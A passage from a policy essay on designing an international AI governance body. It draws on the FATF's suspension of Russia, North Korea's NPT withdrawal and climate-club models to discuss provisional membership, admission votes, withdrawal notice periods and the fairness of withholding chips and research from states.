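When a body cannot take benefits back, it can hand them over in stages. Suppose that membership is again worth 10 and compliance costs 6, but the only penalty is to stop future benefits. If the state receives everything on the first day, a cheat keeps all 10, while an honest member is left with 4. Now suppose that the state receives 2 at first and the other 8 only after checks that catch 80% of cheats. The cheat can expect:

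*2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.6*

Provisional membership makes complying slightly better than not complying only if the early benefits are small and the body checks compliance before granting the valuable ones. An AI body could give a provisional member incident warnings, training and a seat without a vote, then add chips and sensitive research after the member's first full audit.

Provisional membership has a precedent in world trade. Switzerland joined the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, provisionally in 1958 and became a full member in 1966. Eight years would be far too long for an AI governance body, so provisional status should end on a fixed date, when the state either becomes a full member or is removed.

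The IMF set no deadline for accepting Article VIII, so countries could belong to the Fund for years before doing so. More than half of the yearly observations in von Stein's data came from members that had not yet accepted it. A lower tier of membership may be a useful first step, but some states will stay there if it gives them most of what they want.

*Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) proposes linking the tiers. Countries in the second tier must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price or face tariffs, so they have to do more whenever the first tier does. In the paper's model, the stable first tier consists of only the United States and the European Union, but emissions are reduced by four and a half times as much as under uncoordinated action. An AI body could similarly require second-tier members to adopt each new testing standard a year after the frontier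 states do.

Membership tiers can also reward financial contributions rather than safety. Belfield's proposal for a joint project between the United States, its allies and AI companies draws on the F-35 fighter programme, which had three tiers of partners. A partner's tier reflected how much it paid, how much technology it received and how early it got the aircraft. Ranking members by financial contribution would be reasonable for sharing a project's costs, but a safety body should promote states for passing audits.

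### Votes on admission and exemptions for founders

Existing members are poor judges of a newcomer because they have interests of their own. If chips are scarce, another member means more competition for them. A decision by consensus makes this worse as the body grows. Suppose that each of 30 members has an independent 2% chance of objecting to a qualified applicant for reasons unrelated to safety. The chance that nobody objects is:

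*0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%*

With 60 members, a qualified applicant's chance of admission falls to about 30%, even if each member is nearly always fair. Admission should therefore follow the auditors' findings unless a large majority overturns them. Members could vote separately on access to sensitive projects.

A body that admitted only fully compliant founders could not start, because the European Union, the United States, China and Norway all have gaps in their rules. The world trade system solved this problem in 1947 by letting its original members keep older laws that conflicted with some of its rules, and some of those exemptions lasted for decades.

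A time limit would be better than a permanent exemption for founders. They could take their seats immediately but would have to pass the same audit as everyone else within 18 months. A founder that failed would automatically lose its vote and its access to new benefits until it passed. The penalty has to be automatic because few members would vote to punish the United States or China. Either country might still refuse to join on those terms, and the others would then have to decide whether a body with a permanent exemption was better than none.

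### Reviews and the suspension of Russia

Regular reviews let a body respond before a small failure becomes a reason for expulsion. In its new round of evaluations, the FATF gives countries a roadmap of recommended actions with deadlines (FATF, 2026). An AI body could do the same and withhold slightly more of the benefits of membership each time a member missed a deadline, beginning with new chips.

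The FATF's treatment of Russia shows how a body can suspend a state without ending its duties. According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine reacts to FATF failing to blacklist Russia*, after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia lost its leadership and advisory roles, its part in decisions on standards and membership, and its right to supply assessors in June, and faced further restrictions in October. On 24 February 2023, the FATF suspended Russia's membership, its first suspension of any member, according to Debevoise's *FATF Suspends the Russian Federation's Membership* (2023).

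Under the suspension statement, which FATF (2024) republished a year later, Russia still had to apply the standards and pay its dues. Russia kept its full rights in the Eurasian regional body. FATF members would consider at every plenary meeting whether to lift or change the restrictions.

The FATF suspended Russia because, it said, the war violated the organisation's principles and the commitment to cooperation underlying members' agreement to apply its standards, not because Russia had failed an evaluation. Ukraine also wanted it to blacklist Russia, but the FATF's president, Elisa de Anda, explained that suspension was "different than any process of greylisting or blacklisting", as AML Intelligence (2025) reported. A state can therefore be suspended for political reasons while its rating still depends on its financial controls.

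That separation seems to have preserved some of Russia's incentive to comply. ПРАЙМ's *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году* (2026), a Russian news agency report, says the suspension remained unchanged after the October 2026 plenary. Olga Polyakova, a deputy governor of Russia's central bank, told a parliamentary committee that the bank was preparing seriously for an FATF assessment in 2028 because trade with friendly countries depended on it. She also said that Russia had faced 14 attempts to put it on one of the lists.

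A Russian official has an incentive to describe the country as cooperative, and preparing for an assessment does not prove that Russia's controls work. By February 2024, FATF members were also worried about Russia's growing financial links with countries under FATF countermeasures. Suspension may have encouraged Russia to rely more on partners that care less about the rules.

An AI body should still copy the main features. A suspended state should lose its vote, its inspectors' posts and its access to sensitive research, but inspections and incident reporting should continue, because the other members would otherwise lose information about the state that worried them most. The founding agreement should also specify whether members may suspend a state for conduct unrelated to AI. Allowing this will lead rivals to treat every dispute as a threat to their membership, but forbidding it could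 leave members sharing technology with a state that is attacking one of them. Members could resolve this by restricting the state's access to the technology without suspending its other rights.

### North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, after the Soviet Union promised it nuclear power reactors if it did. It was supposed to accept full-scope safeguards within 18 months, but its agreement with the IAEA took effect only in 1992. Inspectors soon found evidence that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA demanded access to two more sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty.

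The NPT lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice ran out. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The deal broke down in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993.

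NPT members never agreed whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. The UN Security Council imposed no penalty for it, and adopted broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

The joining-and-cheating model leaves out withdrawal. A state that expects inspectors to catch it cheating can quit first, avoid part of the penalty, and keep the equipment and knowledge it acquired as a member. The remaining penalty may not deter a government that values a weapon more than trade or aid.

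A three-month notice period is especially dangerous for AI. On the earlier figures, about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so a state could announce its withdrawal, start the run and finish it before the notice expired. An AI agreement should therefore require at least a year's notice, with inspections throughout, and should stop deliveries of chips and sensitive research as soon as a state gives notice. The state should remain answerable for violations it committed as a member.

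None of these terms would physically stop a government from expelling inspectors. Belfield describes a possible chip that slows down or stops unless its digital certificate is regularly renewed. Members could then slow or disable chips they had already delivered by withholding renewal. But the feature would have to resist tampering by a determined state, and whoever controlled the certificates would have great power over every importer. Many governments would refuse to use such chips in hospitals or ministries.

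Banning withdrawal is a poor alternative. States cannot formally cancel their acceptance of the IMF's Article VIII, yet signatories still restricted payments in about a quarter of the country-years studied. A permanent commitment might also discourage cautious states from joining.

### Would withholding benefits entrench the leading states?

The states that control the best chips and models would have the most to offer and therefore the most power to set conditions. They could describe a commercial advantage as a safety measure, and countries without their own chip industry would have to comply or fall further behind. Belfield acknowledges that critics have made a similar complaint about the NPT, which divides states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. Chayes and Chayes were similarly suspicious of treaty sanctions because only major powers can impose them alone.

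The club model gives this objection some support. In Nordhaus's results, about 12% of the regional outcomes were worse than with no cooperation. South Africa and a group of Eurasian countries lost most often, because their economies produced a lot of carbon for their size. They had to make expensive emission cuts or accept tariffs. Countries with weak regulators could be in the same position under an AI agreement, even if they had done little to create the danger.

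Belfield replies mainly that the leading states already restrict chips, and that a Secure Chips Agreement would at least tell an excluded state what it had to do to gain access. This is a good argument if members must sell to any state that meets the conditions. If the United States could certify China's safety rules and still refuse to sell it chips for strategic reasons, the agreement would add conditions without removing the existing restrictions.

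Belfield also wants the restrictions to cover very few products. A 2024 estimate put the most advanced AI chips at less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Most businesses and universities could therefore still buy ordinary computers. These small shares understate the effect on AI, however, because companies use the same advanced chips to train and run large models. The agreement should allow an uncertified state to buy enough advanced chips for hospitals, research and public services, up to a limit well below what a frontier training run needs.

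Another reply is to give poorer members more than permission to buy. Belfield wants an AI agency to promote access to AI as well as check its use, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Before France's 2025 AI summit, Anne Bouverot, who led it, proposed a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a scheme to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries. Such help would make membership more valuable to states with little bargaining power. It could also pay for regulators, reducing the cost of compliance.

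States that must follow a body's rules without being full members should have some say in those rules. In February 2026, the FATF's plenary agreed on measures to give its regional bodies a greater voice in its work (FATF, 2026). An AI body could give host states and provisional members a vote on the standards for data centres, while leaving the details of frontier testing to a technical committee.

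It is much harder to make the penalties apply to the leading AI states. Other states in the chip supply chain have some leverage over the United States, but Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on American military support and would be very reluctant to cut off American companies. A public finding against the United States and an automatic loss of its vote would be more credible than a chip embargo. If the founders would not accept even those penalties, poorer states would have good reason to see the body as a way to preserve the existing order.
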